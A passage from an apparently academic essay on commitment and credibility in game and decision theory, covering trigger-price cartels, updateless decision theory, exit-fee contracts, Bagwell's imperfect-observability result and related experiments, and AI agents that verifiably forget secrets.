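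The trials show that some people will pay for a strong commitment and that the offer can change what they do. They provide less evidence about why others refused. Some may have trusted their own resolve, and others may not have foreseen that they would need help. Strotz suggests that people may also refuse because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep their options open.

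None of this settles what an ideal agent could do. McClennen can accept that most smokers lack the resolve he thinks a rational person can have. Someone who follows good policies might also want to put down a deposit if she doubted that she would follow them while craving a cigarette. All three views are therefore consistent with people paying to bind themselves.

### What would tell the views apart

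A better test would look at people who have no bond. A researcher could tell one group in advance about a choice like the hitchhiker's and ask them to decide how they will act, while another group faces the same choice without warning. Everyone would act in private, with no penalty for taking the money.

- If only binding affects what people do, nearly everyone in both groups will keep the money.
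- If resolutions work, more people will pay in the group that decided beforehand.
- If people follow the policy they would have chosen, the two groups will pay equally often, and often enough to make them worth rescuing.

The researcher could then lengthen the delay between the decision and the choice, to see whether resolutions fade and policies do not.

Conscience makes the results hard to interpret, because a sceptic can say that anyone who paid did so to avoid guilt, and that the guilt acted as a bond. The researcher could test this by raising the amount at stake. Someone who would pay up to $200 to avoid guilt will keep a promise that costs $150 and break one that costs $250. Someone who doesn't reconsider whether to keep the promise should be less sensitive to the amount, although a large enough sum might make anyone reconsider.

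Such an experiment could show that people keep commitments for years with nothing forcing them to, which would refute the claim that nobody can. Whether they are right to do so would still have to be argued, because someone who thinks only binding counts could accept every result and say that keeping the commitments was a mistake.

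## Whether commitments survive complex evidence

Unlike the hitchhiker, who knows when he has reached town, the two shops that vowed to punish each other for secret discounts can only infer a discount from a signal, such as a fall in sales.

Suppose the signal appears in 90 per cent of the months when the partner cheats and in 10 per cent of the months when the partner is honest. If partners cheat one month in ten, then over 1,000 months the signal will appear in 90 of the 100 months with cheating and in 90 of the 900 honest months. A shop that punishes after every signal will therefore start half of its price wars against honest partners.

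The accusations become less reliable as partners cheat less. If partners cheat only one month in a hundred, the same signal gives 9 correct accusations and 99 false ones, so about 92 per cent of those accused are innocent. If the threat deters all cheating, everyone punished is innocent.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

A shop might decide to punish only when it is fairly sure that its partner cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why this can destroy the agreement. In their model, several firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce or how strong demand is. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, each producing what is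 best for it given what the others produce, and then hold back output again.

No firm ever cheats in this model, and every firm can work out that the others have no reason to. So when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that demand was weak. They start the punishment anyway, because otherwise nothing would stop a firm from overproducing.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each episode of competition lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. To see the incentives, suppose that a firm earns 10 in a normal week and 6 in a week of competition. Forty good weeks and ten bad ones average 9.2, so an episode costs the firm 10 × (9.2 − 6) = 32 compared with its average profit. Suppose also that overproducing for a week earns it an extra 1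 and raises the chance of an episode from 2.5 to 6.5 per cent. It then gains 1 and loses

0.04 × 32 = 1.28

on average, so it keeps to its share. If the firms overlooked low prices whenever they were sure that nobody had cheated, they would overlook all of them. The expected loss of 1.28 would disappear, and every firm would overproduce.

A single firm in the model needs no resolve to take part in an episode, because once the others have gone back to competing, it does best to compete too. But the firms are tempted to agree together to skip the episode just this once, which is the kind of renegotiation that weakened the store's threat.

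A shop that has to start a price war alone is in a worse position if its commitment is weak. It must harm both itself and a partner it believes is innocent to preserve an incentive that has already worked this month. A defender of resolve can still appeal to Gauthier's test. A cartel member averages 9.2 a week with the agreement and would earn 6 without it, so even during a price war it can expect to do better than if it had never joined. The store's one-off threat failed this test because the store had nothing more to gain from it once the rival had opened.

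When the evidence is weak, punishing more often but less harshly usually wastes money. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce's explanation that reacting to a wider range of outcomes distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. Suppose that a shop gains 4 by cheating for a month. With the signal above, cheating raises its chance of punishment from 10 to 90 per cent, so the penalty has to be at least 4/0.8 = 5, and an honest shop loses an average of 0.5 a month to false alarms. If its partner reacts only to very steep falls in sales, which follow half of all cheating but only 1 per cent of honest months, the penalty has to be about 8.2, but an honest shop loses only 0.08 a month. The partner then has to carry out a harsher punishment, which will usually take a larger bond or more resolve.

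### Evidence that nobody planned for

The shops at least know what kinds of signal they might receive. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it. An unplanned observation is information the agent has not decided how to respond to, including the results of its own thinking.

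Even when an agent can anticipate every possible observation, there are soon too many combinations to plan for. With n yes-or-no observations, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers, and a complete policy is a table with an entry for each. Ten observations need 1,024 entries, and thirty need more than a billion. Choosing the best table is harder still, because if the agent can respond in two ways to each sequence, five observations already allow about 4.3 billion tables. When others can predict the agent, what it would do in one situation may also affect what happens in any other, and describing all those influences takes roughly 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ numbers. An agent could shorten the table by grouping similar situations, but Diffractor knew of no principled way to do so.

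Even with a faster computer, a shop could not plan its response to all the information it acts on. To fill in even one entry in its table, it has to estimate how much a price war would cost it and how far its willingness to fight deters cheating. Different estimates would have led it to make a different entry, so it is acting on those estimates, but its table covers only sales figures. It could add an entry for every estimate it might reach, but it would need further estimates to fill those in, and it has no plan for responding to those either. Putting everything into its starting beliefs would not solve the problem, because it would still have to calculate what those beliefs imply, and it has no plan for the results.

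Any commitment an agent makes therefore relies on some thinking that the agent did not plan for. If the agent commits early, it relies on less of that thinking.

### The case for deciding later

An agent that has no plan for something can wait until it finds out. Let x be what it will learn, y its act, and f(x, y) the value of the result. Then

maxᵧ E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[maxᵧ f(x, y)]

On the left, the agent picks one act to cover every case. On the right, it learns x and then picks the best act for that case, so it can expect to do at least as well.

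Suppose a shop has accused a partner of cheating, and half of accused partners did cheat. An audit would show whether this one did. Punishing a cheat is worth 6 to the shop, punishing an honest partner is worth −4, and not punishing is worth 0. If the shop has to decide now, it punishes and expects ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. If it waits for the audit, it punishes only a cheat and expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3.

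The shop could also get 3 by committing in advance to punish if the audit finds cheating. Waiting helps only when the agent will learn something that it could not write into a plan. The inequality also assumes that the probability of each x does not depend on how the agent will decide. This assumption fails for the hitchhiker, who reaches town only if he would pay there.

Diffractor argues that an agent can expect to gain by waiting if it expects its later self to value each act at least as highly as it now values committing to that act. This condition can fail when the other side can see a commitment made now but cannot work out what the agent will decide later. The house seller, for example, could check the buyer's bet but could not judge his resolve, so the buyer had to bet before they bargained. The condition can also fail when the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable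 way, as Ulysses does when he thinks about standing at the door of the bar.

### Which earlier judgement to follow

If an agent should sometimes act on its earlier beliefs, it has to know how far back to go. Diffractor proposes that it follow the latest version of itself that could still make a commitment, had a view about what it would achieve, and had not yet seen the commitment's effects. For the hitchhiker, that is himself in the desert just before the driver decides, and for the woman Omega asks for $100, it is herself just before the coin toss. When an act matters only for its future consequences, the agent should use its present beliefs.

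Diffractor gives a reason against each alternative:

- A later self than the one proposed would point out that the ride or the coin toss is already over, and would see no reason to pay.
- A much earlier self would rather leave the decision to someone better informed, as long as there was still time to commit.
- The agent cannot consult its future self, because it does not yet have that self's beliefs.
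- A self in some other possible world never had the power to bind this one. There may not even be a fact about what the agent would have believed if, say, the digits of pi had been different.

The agent then adds up the future consequences of an act, judged by its present beliefs, and the act's other benefits, judged by its earlier self's beliefs. Its promises are therefore soft constraints that higher stakes can override. In Diffractor's example, a promise suited to saving a life may not hold when the world is at stake. If the agent can save the world and also keep the promise while sacrificing less than the value of one life, it should do both.

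The hitchhiker, for example, values his rescue at $1,000,000. He should still pay the driver if he could instead spend the $1,000 on medicine worth $5,000 to him, but not if he could spend it on a cure worth $2,000,000 to him. The driver loses almost nothing by accepting the soft promise, since very few passengers will find a use for $1,000 that they value more than their lives.

This proposal would let an agent keep most of its promises without foreseeing everything, but it is unfinished. Diffractor admits to still being somewhat confused about when to defer to one's past self, and says that the argument for the method rests on strong assumptions. The series was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but it lists only five. The proposal still sets a useful standard: an agent that keeps thinking should never do worse than if it had committed to a plan based on plannable observations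 and ignored its later thoughts.

### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An agent may also learn that it had left out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her perfectly. If he expects her to drive straight on whatever he does, he swerves and she loses nothing. If he expects her to give way, he drives on and she loses 1 by swerving. If they crash, she loses 10.

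Alice therefore adopts a policy of never swerving. Then she sees her opponent driving straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy and never swerve. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this thought, keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she would have been right to give to crazy opponents at the start if she had thought of them. A policy of driving on is worth −10p and a policy of swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10.

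Alice still asks only which policy would have been best from the start, with the missing possibility included. An agent that updated in the usual way on what she has just seen would instead swerve simply because the other car was not going to.

An ordinary opponent can take advantage of her open-mindedness. If he foresees that the thought of crazy opponents will make her swerve, he can drive straight to make her think of them. Suppose p, the probability that her opponent is crazy, is 0.2. Against ordinary opponents, she loses 1 that she would have kept by being stubborn, which lowers her average payoff by 0.8. Against crazy ones, she loses 1 instead of 10, which raises it by 1.8. Overall, she averages 1 more than if she were stubborn, although most of the opponents who make her swerve are exploiting her.

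Alice could decide to be open-minded except where this would let someone exploit her. In this game, she would then have to go back to never swerving, which she now considers the worse policy. Macé and colleagues conclude that no rule can always select the policy that is best by the agent's revised starting beliefs and also always prevent exploitation. They prioritize selecting the best policy, which seems right for Alice, because protecting herself would leave her worse off than being exploited.

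Alice might have prepared for surprises by starting with some probability that everything she had thought of was wrong. According to a reply in the discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, this could prevent some bad commitments, but she still has to decide what to do when she thinks of a specific possibility.

Macé and colleagues also give reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. It might want to save computing time, or it might expect to pick up beliefs or preferences that it would now reject. Other agents might also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make the commitment more effective against them. An agent that commits early to get ahead of a rival has this last reason to become closed-minded, even though it has considered very little by then.

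### When the starting beliefs are bad

Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent may need to revise its starting beliefs even if they left nothing out. In the paper's example, Omega comes back every week and asks the woman for another $100 because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid. By her starting beliefs, each payment is as worthwhile as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world she knows is not real.

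Demski's other example is an agent that initially gives a probability of one half to living in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega on Earth, even after learning that there are no such lizards. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn what kind of world it lives in, but broad beliefs include many strange possibilities, and an updateless agent may keep acting on them whatever it sees.

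One remedy is for the agent to update late. It acts on the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time moves forward without limit as the agent gains experience. If the woman acted on year-old beliefs, she would pay for about a year after the toss and then stop. This would limit her loss after tails to about $5,200, but if the coin landed heads, Omega would also stop paying her after about a year. Demski uses this rule mainly to show that an agent following standard updateless decision theory can refuse to learn, and does not claim that rationality requires it.

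In the post, Demski considers the objection that any agent that updates has a reason to bind itself beforehand not to update. Demski replies that this assumes the agent's starting beliefs are good. People are still finding out which starting beliefs they ought to have, so they should not lock in their first attempt. Nor has anyone proved that an updateless agent would leave its own way of deciding unchanged. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of the theory.

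An agent that revises its beliefs to add new hypotheses can also lose the usual guarantee that it will converge on the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, found that an earlier method for adding hypotheses has this problem, though a repaired version keeps a form of the guarantee.

### Contracts with an exit fee

Two parties who cannot foresee everything can use a leveled commitment contract, in which either side may withdraw at any time by paying the other a fee fixed in advance. Neither has to prove anything about its reasons, and the size of the fee sets the level of commitment. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, compare this with a contract that lists what each side must do in every contingency. Such a list has three weaknesses: the parties may not know what could happen, the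 combinations of events soon become too many to list, and sometimes only one party can observe an event and can gain by lying about it.

In the main example, a contractor needs a task done and a contractee could do it. Both expect offers from other people later. The contractor's best alternative will cost it anything from 0 to 100, and the contractee's best alternative will pay it anything from 0 to 110, with every price in each range equally likely. If they wait, the contractor therefore expects to pay 50 and the contractee to earn 55. No binding contract suits both, because the contractor would refuse any price above 50 and the contractee any price below 55.

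Suppose instead that they agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. The contractor leaves if it finds someone who will do the task for less than 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225. The contractee, who has to announce its decision first, could be expected to leave for any offer above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But it also hopes that the contractor will leave and pay it 30. It therefore holds out until its own offer exceeds

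52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30) / 0.775 ≈ 87

On average, the contractor now pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the contractee earns about 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because each can take an unusually good offer when one comes. Sandholm and Lesser prove more generally that, under mild conditions, an agreement with exit fees can make both sides better off than any given binding contract.

In the same example, a contractee that gets an offer of 80 would earn 60 by paying the fee and leaving, but it stays and usually ends up with only 52.5. Both sides may even stay in a contract that both would rather pay to leave. When one side does leave, the other can lose more than the leaver gains.

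An exit fee is a bond that goes to the other party if an agent leaves the contract. It makes the contract strong against temptations smaller than the fee, but not against larger ones. Parties often want this when they can't tell in advance which temptations will be good reasons to leave. But someone has to collect the fee, so only agents who could already have made a strong commitment can use one.

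### Every escape clause is also an excuse

Whether an exception helps depends on who can use it. When a shop gained 4 by cheating and the signal was right nine times in ten, its partner needed a penalty of 5. Suppose the partner hears the accused shop's explanation before punishing it. If the hearing clears half of the innocent and none of the guilty, a cheat's chance of punishment is 0.9 and an honest shop's is 0.05, so a penalty of 4/0.85 ≈ 4.7 is enough. Honest shops then lose about 0.24 a month to false alarms instead of 0.5. But cheats have more time than honest shops to prepare a story. If the hearing clears half of the cheats and none of the innocent, a cheat's chance of punishment falls to 0.45, while an honest shop's stays at 0.1. The penalty then has to be 4/0.35 ≈ 11.4, and honest shops lose about 1.14 a month.

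The agent that made the commitment may also want an excuse to break it. A shop that wants to avoid a price war will easily believe that this month's figures are unusual. Soft promises and open-minded policies are vulnerable to this, because the agent decides for itself whether the stakes are high enough or the new possibility likely enough. An exit fee makes acting on the excuse expensive, because the agent has to pay it whatever it believes.

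A strict commitment prevents an agent from accepting false excuses, but also from making exceptions when punishment would be a mistake. Suppose a shop has a machine that automatically starts a price war after every bad month. No partner can avoid punishment by making excuses, but the shop will also punish its partners when business was bad because a flood closed the street.

To settle how much revision to allow, one would need to know how often a new consideration is genuine and how much is at stake. Suppose that accepting it saves the agent s when it is genuine and costs c when someone has planted it or the agent has talked itself into it. The agent should accept considerations of that kind if the share that are genuine is above

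c / (s + c)

For Alice, s is 9 and c is 1, which gives the same threshold of one in ten. This threshold already assumes that every ordinary opponent will exploit her. In general, an agent has to use the share that will hold once others know how it revises its commitments, since they will plant more false reasons if these work.

Researchers could estimate these shares by having people or programs make repeated deals in which only the researcher knows which emergencies are real. Some pairs would have binding contracts, others would judge their own exceptions, and others would pay a fee to leave. The results would show how many invented emergencies each arrangement leads to, and whether real emergencies cause large enough losses to justify that arrangement. An experiment could not determine which starting beliefs an agent should return to, or whether an updateless agent with beliefs broad enough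 to learn from can actually learn. Demski lists the second question as an open problem.

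## Whether others can verify a commitment

A shop that has vowed to start a price war if its partner cheats has to find out whether the partner cheated. The partner also has to find out whether the shop would go through with the price war, because the vow deters the partner only if it believes the shop would.

Others can check a commitment at two points. Before they rely on it, they can check that the agent is committed, as the driver does when she reads the hitchhiker's face. Later, they can check that the agent did what it committed to do, as she does when she counts the money in town. Either check can be available without the other. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the scanner reads the woman's intention at midnight, and nobody checks whether she drinks the toxin. A driver who can't read faces finds out whether her passenger pays only after she has made the trip.

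What others most need to verify depends on what holds the agent to its word. A bond works only if someone would notice a breach and take the bond away. Catching breaches does nothing to hold an agent that relies on resolve or a good policy, but others won't trust that agent unless they know beforehand that it decides this way.

### Catching a breach afterwards

Suppose the driver can't wait at the ATM, so the man promises to post her the $1,000. If he keeps the money, he can blame the post. An agent who gains g by a breach, and whom someone catches with probability d, loses d × b on average, where b is the bond. The commitment is therefore strong when

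b ≥ g / d

If a court would detect the man's lie one time in five, a $5,000 bond is needed to hold him to a $1,000 payment. If the court would detect the lie only one time in a hundred, the bond must be $100,000. A man who owns only $3,000 cannot make a strong commitment to make the payment unless the court would detect the lie at least one time in three.

Money sometimes gets lost in the post, so the court, like the shops, may punish someone honest. If it does so with probability f, the bond has to be at least g / (d − f), and no bond is large enough when f is as high as d. If d is one in five and f is one in twenty, the minimum bond is about $6,667, and an honest man loses $333 of it on average. He would accept those terms to save his life, but not for a lift worth $1,200 to him.

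Conscience is an unusual bond in this respect, because it works even if nobody else could ever find out about the breach.

A commitment is ex post verifiable if others can detect a breach by watching what the agent did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that this property is close to necessary for any outside enforcement, whether by courts or through reputation. Whether a promise is verifiable depends partly on its wording. In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. A promise not to send the navy is ex post verifiable, since anyone can watch for ships, while a promise to negotiate in good faith is not.

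Promises to act at random look harder to check. If a country promises to give way with a probability of one third and then doesn't, it may have cheated, or the draw may not have required it to give way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose making the draw checkable, using public randomness or a cryptographic coin toss that neither side can rig.

When a threat works, the agent never has to carry it out, so the target can't check afterwards whether the agent would have done so. The target has to rely on what it could find out beforehand.

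### Seeing that an agent is committed

A watch or a burned bridge is easy to inspect. With a weak commitment, others have to learn how the agent will decide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld contrast ex post verifiable promises with schemes in which a person credibly gives a representative different goals from her own. Such schemes need a great deal of transparency into the representative's decision-making, which they think is unattainable when the decisions take place in the minds of the people concerned. (Computer programs that can read each other's code are in a better position.)

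A record of kept promises helps, but it doesn't show why the agent kept them. Someone who has repaid twenty small loans may be resolute, or may only want people to keep lending to him. Both kinds of borrower behave alike until a final, larger loan, when they no longer have a reputation to protect. The lender most needs to tell them apart before making that loan.

A strong commitment seems much easier to verify in advance than a weak one. But a result in game theory suggests that the slightest doubt about what others can see may make a strong commitment worthless.

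### Bagwell's result

The leader in this game is a firm that irrevocably chooses either a large output (S) or a moderate one (C). A rival firm, the follower, then chooses either a small output (S) or a moderate one (C). The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, the economists whose models of competition produce the two outcomes. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower gives way (S) | Follower holds her ground (C) |
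|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot (S) | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount (C) | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader chooses C, which earns it 1 more than S whatever she does. She expects this and holds her ground, so both get 4. If she sees the choice perfectly, the leader chooses S. She then gets 2 by giving way and 1 by holding her ground, so she gives way, and the leader gets 5.

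Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's choice slightly imperfectly, for example through a report that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If she were certain that the leader would choose S, she would give way regardless of the report, because she would take any report of C to be a mistake. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, so the two can't settle on S. They can settle on C, because a follower who is certain of C dismisses any report of S and doesn't give way, and a leader who expects this does best by choosing C.

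If the report has any chance of being wrong, even one in a million, (C, C) is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises (a pure-strategy equilibrium). The leader's commitment is strong because it can't take back its choice, but the follower has already decided what to do and ignores the report.

*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for a follower who can observe the leader's choice perfectly but has to pay a little to do so. If she is already sure what the leader has done, she won't pay to check. In many standard games, both sides then get the same payoffs as if she couldn't observe the choice at all.

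### An equilibrium with some doubt in it

Bagwell's follower ignores the report because she is certain what the leader chose. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the conclusion changes if the players can randomise. If the report is wrong 5 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 95 per cent of the time. The follower always gives way after a report of S, and does so with probability 4/9 after a report of C.

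An example of 10,000 games shows why she is willing to do this. The leader chooses S in 9,500 of them, and 475 of those choices are wrongly reported to her as C. It chooses C in the other 500, and 475 of those are reported correctly. A report of C is therefore right half the time. By giving way, she gains 1 when the report is wrong and loses 1 when it is right, so she is indifferent.

The leader is indifferent too. The follower gives way with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 4/9 ≈ 0.972 if it chooses S, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 4/9 ≈ 0.472 if it chooses C, so it earns

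- 3 + 2 × 0.972 ≈ 4.94 from S,
- 4 + 2 × 0.472 ≈ 4.94 from C.

The noise lowers the leader's payoff by only about 0.06. Because the leader occasionally chooses C, the follower has a reason to take the report into account, and this makes committing to S valuable to the leader.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium for these payoffs. In one, the leader chooses S with high probability. This equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75 per cent of the time, and even at 75 per cent the leader earns 4.5. In another, the leader rarely chooses S and earns about 4.06 when the report is right 95 per cent of the time. Turocy notes that Bagwell himself had pointed out the first equilibrium, so the dispute is about which equilibrium to expect.

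Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of how players select among equilibria, and it picks the one with high commitment. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games with leaders and followers, small amounts of noise leave at least one of the noiseless outcomes nearly intact. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that even contests in which the second player has to buy a more precise signal have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

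A weakness of the mixed equilibrium is that neither player has a reason to randomise in the required proportions. The leader would earn the same 4.94 by choosing C every time, although the follower would eventually notice. But at (C, C), either player loses by changing course. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations of leaders and followers who gradually adopt whatever has been working. Only one of the processes they studied always leads to high commitment, and it requires everyone to keep moving towards the best reply to the whole population's current behaviour. The others can end at (C, C), and in typical cases they always do. When players in a finite population learn from results and very occasionally experiment at random, (C, C) prevails if the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which is 20 players for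 a 5 per cent error.

### What people did with an imperfect signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students in Berlin play a game of this form for money. A leader whose commitment succeeded got 4.80 marks, compared with 3.20 at (C, C). Each of three groups had twenty leaders and twenty followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In two of the groups, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the false one on the outside of the envelope. The follower decided before opening it.

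The number of leaders who chose S, out of twenty, was as follows.

| | No error | 1% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Round 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| Round 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

In the first round, a 10 per cent error discouraged leaders from committing, much as Bagwell's result suggests, but more of them committed with experience. Huck and Müller then ran a longer session with eleven leaders and a 10 per cent error, in which three chose S in the first round and nine in the tenth. Leaders facing a 1 per cent error earned an average of about 4.4 marks a round, more than the 3.20 they would have earned if the noise had destroyed their advantage.

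The followers' behaviour explains why. In the noisy games, they refused to yield after a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases, so they mostly treated the report as accurate, and leaders learned to expect this. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Müller's *The quality of the signal matters* tests whether followers yielded only because they knew that someone else had moved first, and concludes that the quality of the signal was responsible.

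The experiment is weaker evidence that people play the mixed equilibrium itself. So few followers received a report of C that Huck and Müller couldn't tell whether they gave way as often as the theory predicts. The group with perfect signals is also hard to use as a comparison, because some of its leaders moved away from S in later rounds, apparently out of boredom.

Bagwell's result holds for a follower who is certain what the leader has done, but few people in real negotiations are that certain. Anyone with some doubt will learn something even from a poor signal. The result is most worrying where both sides are confident they have worked out what a rational opponent must do.

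### How well the driver has to read faces

The driver in Parfit's story could be in the same position as Bagwell's follower. Suppose that she judges correctly with probability p whether the man would pay, and takes him only if she thinks he would. If he values his rescue at $1,000,000, being someone who pays is worth $999,000 × p to him and being someone who refuses is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p). He does better as a payer when

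p > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.5003

so a driver who reads faces very slightly better than a tossed coin would be good enough. The threshold is this low because his life is worth so much more to him than the fare. If a $1,000 lift were worth only $1,500 to him, she would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the driver acts on her reading, but she may already have a firm belief about how many hitchhikers pay. As before, she gains on average by taking anyone whose chance of paying is above one in twenty. If she reads faces correctly 60 per cent of the time, her reading changes her decision only when between about 3.4 and 7.3 per cent of hitchhikers pay. If fewer pay, she leaves everybody, because even a man who looks honest is too likely to cheat her. If more pay, she takes everybody, even those who look shifty. In either case, becoming a payer does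 not improve the man's chance of a ride.

A driver who reads hitchhikers correctly 99 per cent of the time should act on her reading if between about 0.05 and 84 per cent of them pay. Greater accuracy therefore helps the man mainly by giving her a reason to act on her reading. But if she is completely convinced by the argument that a selfish man never pays, she will treat an honest face as a misreading, however accurate she is, just as Bagwell's follower dismisses a report of S.

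### Contracts that outsiders cannot see

Schelling's house buyer could commit himself through a delegate with a fixed spending limit, but the limit helps only if the seller knows about it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit someone when the other players can't see it.

The leader in Bagwell's game could hire a manager and pay him to choose S. But if the follower can't see the contract, her choice can't depend on it, and the leader would earn 1 more by paying the manager to choose C instead. The follower expects this, so she and the leader each get 4, as they would without a manager. Katz argues that unseen contracts add no new Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that two conditions hold: a contract exists that would solve the usual problems of employing someone, and the employer and the manager have the same preferences over income and effort.

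He adds that these conditions typically fail. An employer who can't see how hard a manager works may pay him by the amount he sells. If everyone knows that firms in this trade have to pay their managers this way, the follower can predict, without seeing the manager's contract, that he will choose the large output. Terms that the employer wrote only to deal with effort and risk then commit the manager in the market too. The follower believes the contract has these terms because the employer would have wanted them even if there were no follower.

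Even if the follower sees a contract, she can't rely on it if the parties can renegotiate in secret, which Katz also discusses briefly. Suppose the leader publishes a contract that pays the manager to choose S, and the follower gives way. The leader and the manager then have 5 to share if he chooses S and 6 if he chooses C, so both can gain by secretly replacing the contract and splitting the extra 1. The leader has no way to show the follower that no second contract exists, so a follower who knows they can gain this way won't give way.

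Public renegotiation is less damaging here, because the follower would see the new contract before choosing. To deter secret deals, the leader could post a bond that it forfeits if one is discovered. If a secret deal is worth 1 and has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the bond needs to be 10.

### Committing to forget

AI agents may be able to make a commitment that people can't. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) describe agents that commit to forget what they have learned. Several instances of a language model could each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks, and then delete the record of their exchange.

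Their leading application is to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. Suppose an inventor offers a firm a secret process and wants at least 60 for it. The process is worth 100 to the firm if it works, but only one in three such processes works. Without seeing it, the firm will pay no more than about 33. If the inventor explains it, the firm can use it without paying. The inventor foresees this and keeps the process secret, so they don't trade. An AI agent could inspect the process for the firm, then buy it for 60 if it works or forget it if the parties don't agree. The firm would gain 40 from buying a process that works.

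Schlegel and Sun model forgetting as a pill that a player can take once. Afterward, he can no longer distinguish certain situations that he could before. He remembers taking the pill, and the other players see him take it. Forgetting is a case of binding because the firm's agent can't exploit a secret it no longer has.

Outsiders also need to know that the agent has not kept a copy. For this, Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, which are parts of a computer chip that isolate a program even from the machine's owner. A cryptographic procedure called remote attestation lets the inventor verify which program is running there before he sends it anything. They cite measurements in which running programs this way slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent. Attestation also answers the worry that, when programs show each other their code, someone may alter it after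 the inspection.

The inventor's assurance comes almost entirely from this advance check. If the agent leaked the process, the inventor might never find out, or might be unable to prove that the firm hadn't discovered it independently. By the g/d rule, a penalty for leaking would then have to be enormous. The inventor therefore relies heavily on the hardware being secure. Researchers have already extracted secrets from such chips by observing the timing of memory operations, the patterns of memory access and the effects of instructions that a processor runs in advance. Schlegel and Sun mention defences that make such attacks harder, but an inventor with a very valuable secret might still prefer a patent.

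Forgetting can also undo commitments. Schlegel and Sun point out that an agent that has credibly forgotten earlier offers can't maintain a threat based on its reputation for toughness. They consider this an advantage because such reputations can cause long delays in bargaining. But many useful promises also rely on reputation, so forgetting can undermine them too.

### Keeping a commitment that nobody can check

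Suppose the driver asks the hitchhiker to give the $1,000 anonymously to a charity. She can read his face in the desert, but nobody else will ever know whether he gave the money.

If only binding counts, he has no reason to give it unless he would feel guilty. When d is zero, no bond that depends on other people can bind him. An automatic transfer still would, just as binding would help Eve even if nobody else knew about it.

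A defender of resolve can say that he should give the money, since he passes Gauthier's test just as he did when he owed it to the driver. The case is harder if the driver can't read faces and simply took his word. He would have died if he had promised nothing, but an insincere promise would also have saved him. He therefore passes the test if he compares his sincere commitment with silence, but fails if he compares it with a lie. If she would have taken him whatever he said, the commitment gained him nothing and he can keep the money. A private resolution to give up smoking is easier to defend, because the smoker benefits without anyone having to believe him.

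On the view that a good policy needs no separate act of commitment, it doesn't matter that nobody can check whether the hitchhiker gave the money. His decision should depend on how well the driver could read him and whether she acted on what she read. If she acted on it and was right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time, giving the money is the better policy. If she was only guessing, a policy of giving would have cost him $1,000 whenever she took him, without making her more likely to take him, so he should keep the money.

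## What commitments can do for cooperation

The driver acts before the hitchhiker does, so a commitment from the hitchhiker is enough for both to gain. Cooperation is harder when both sides act at once and both can cheat. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Bob, share a well. Each can limit their pumping (cooperate) or pump as much as they like (defect), and neither sees what the other has done until the season ends. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

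| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
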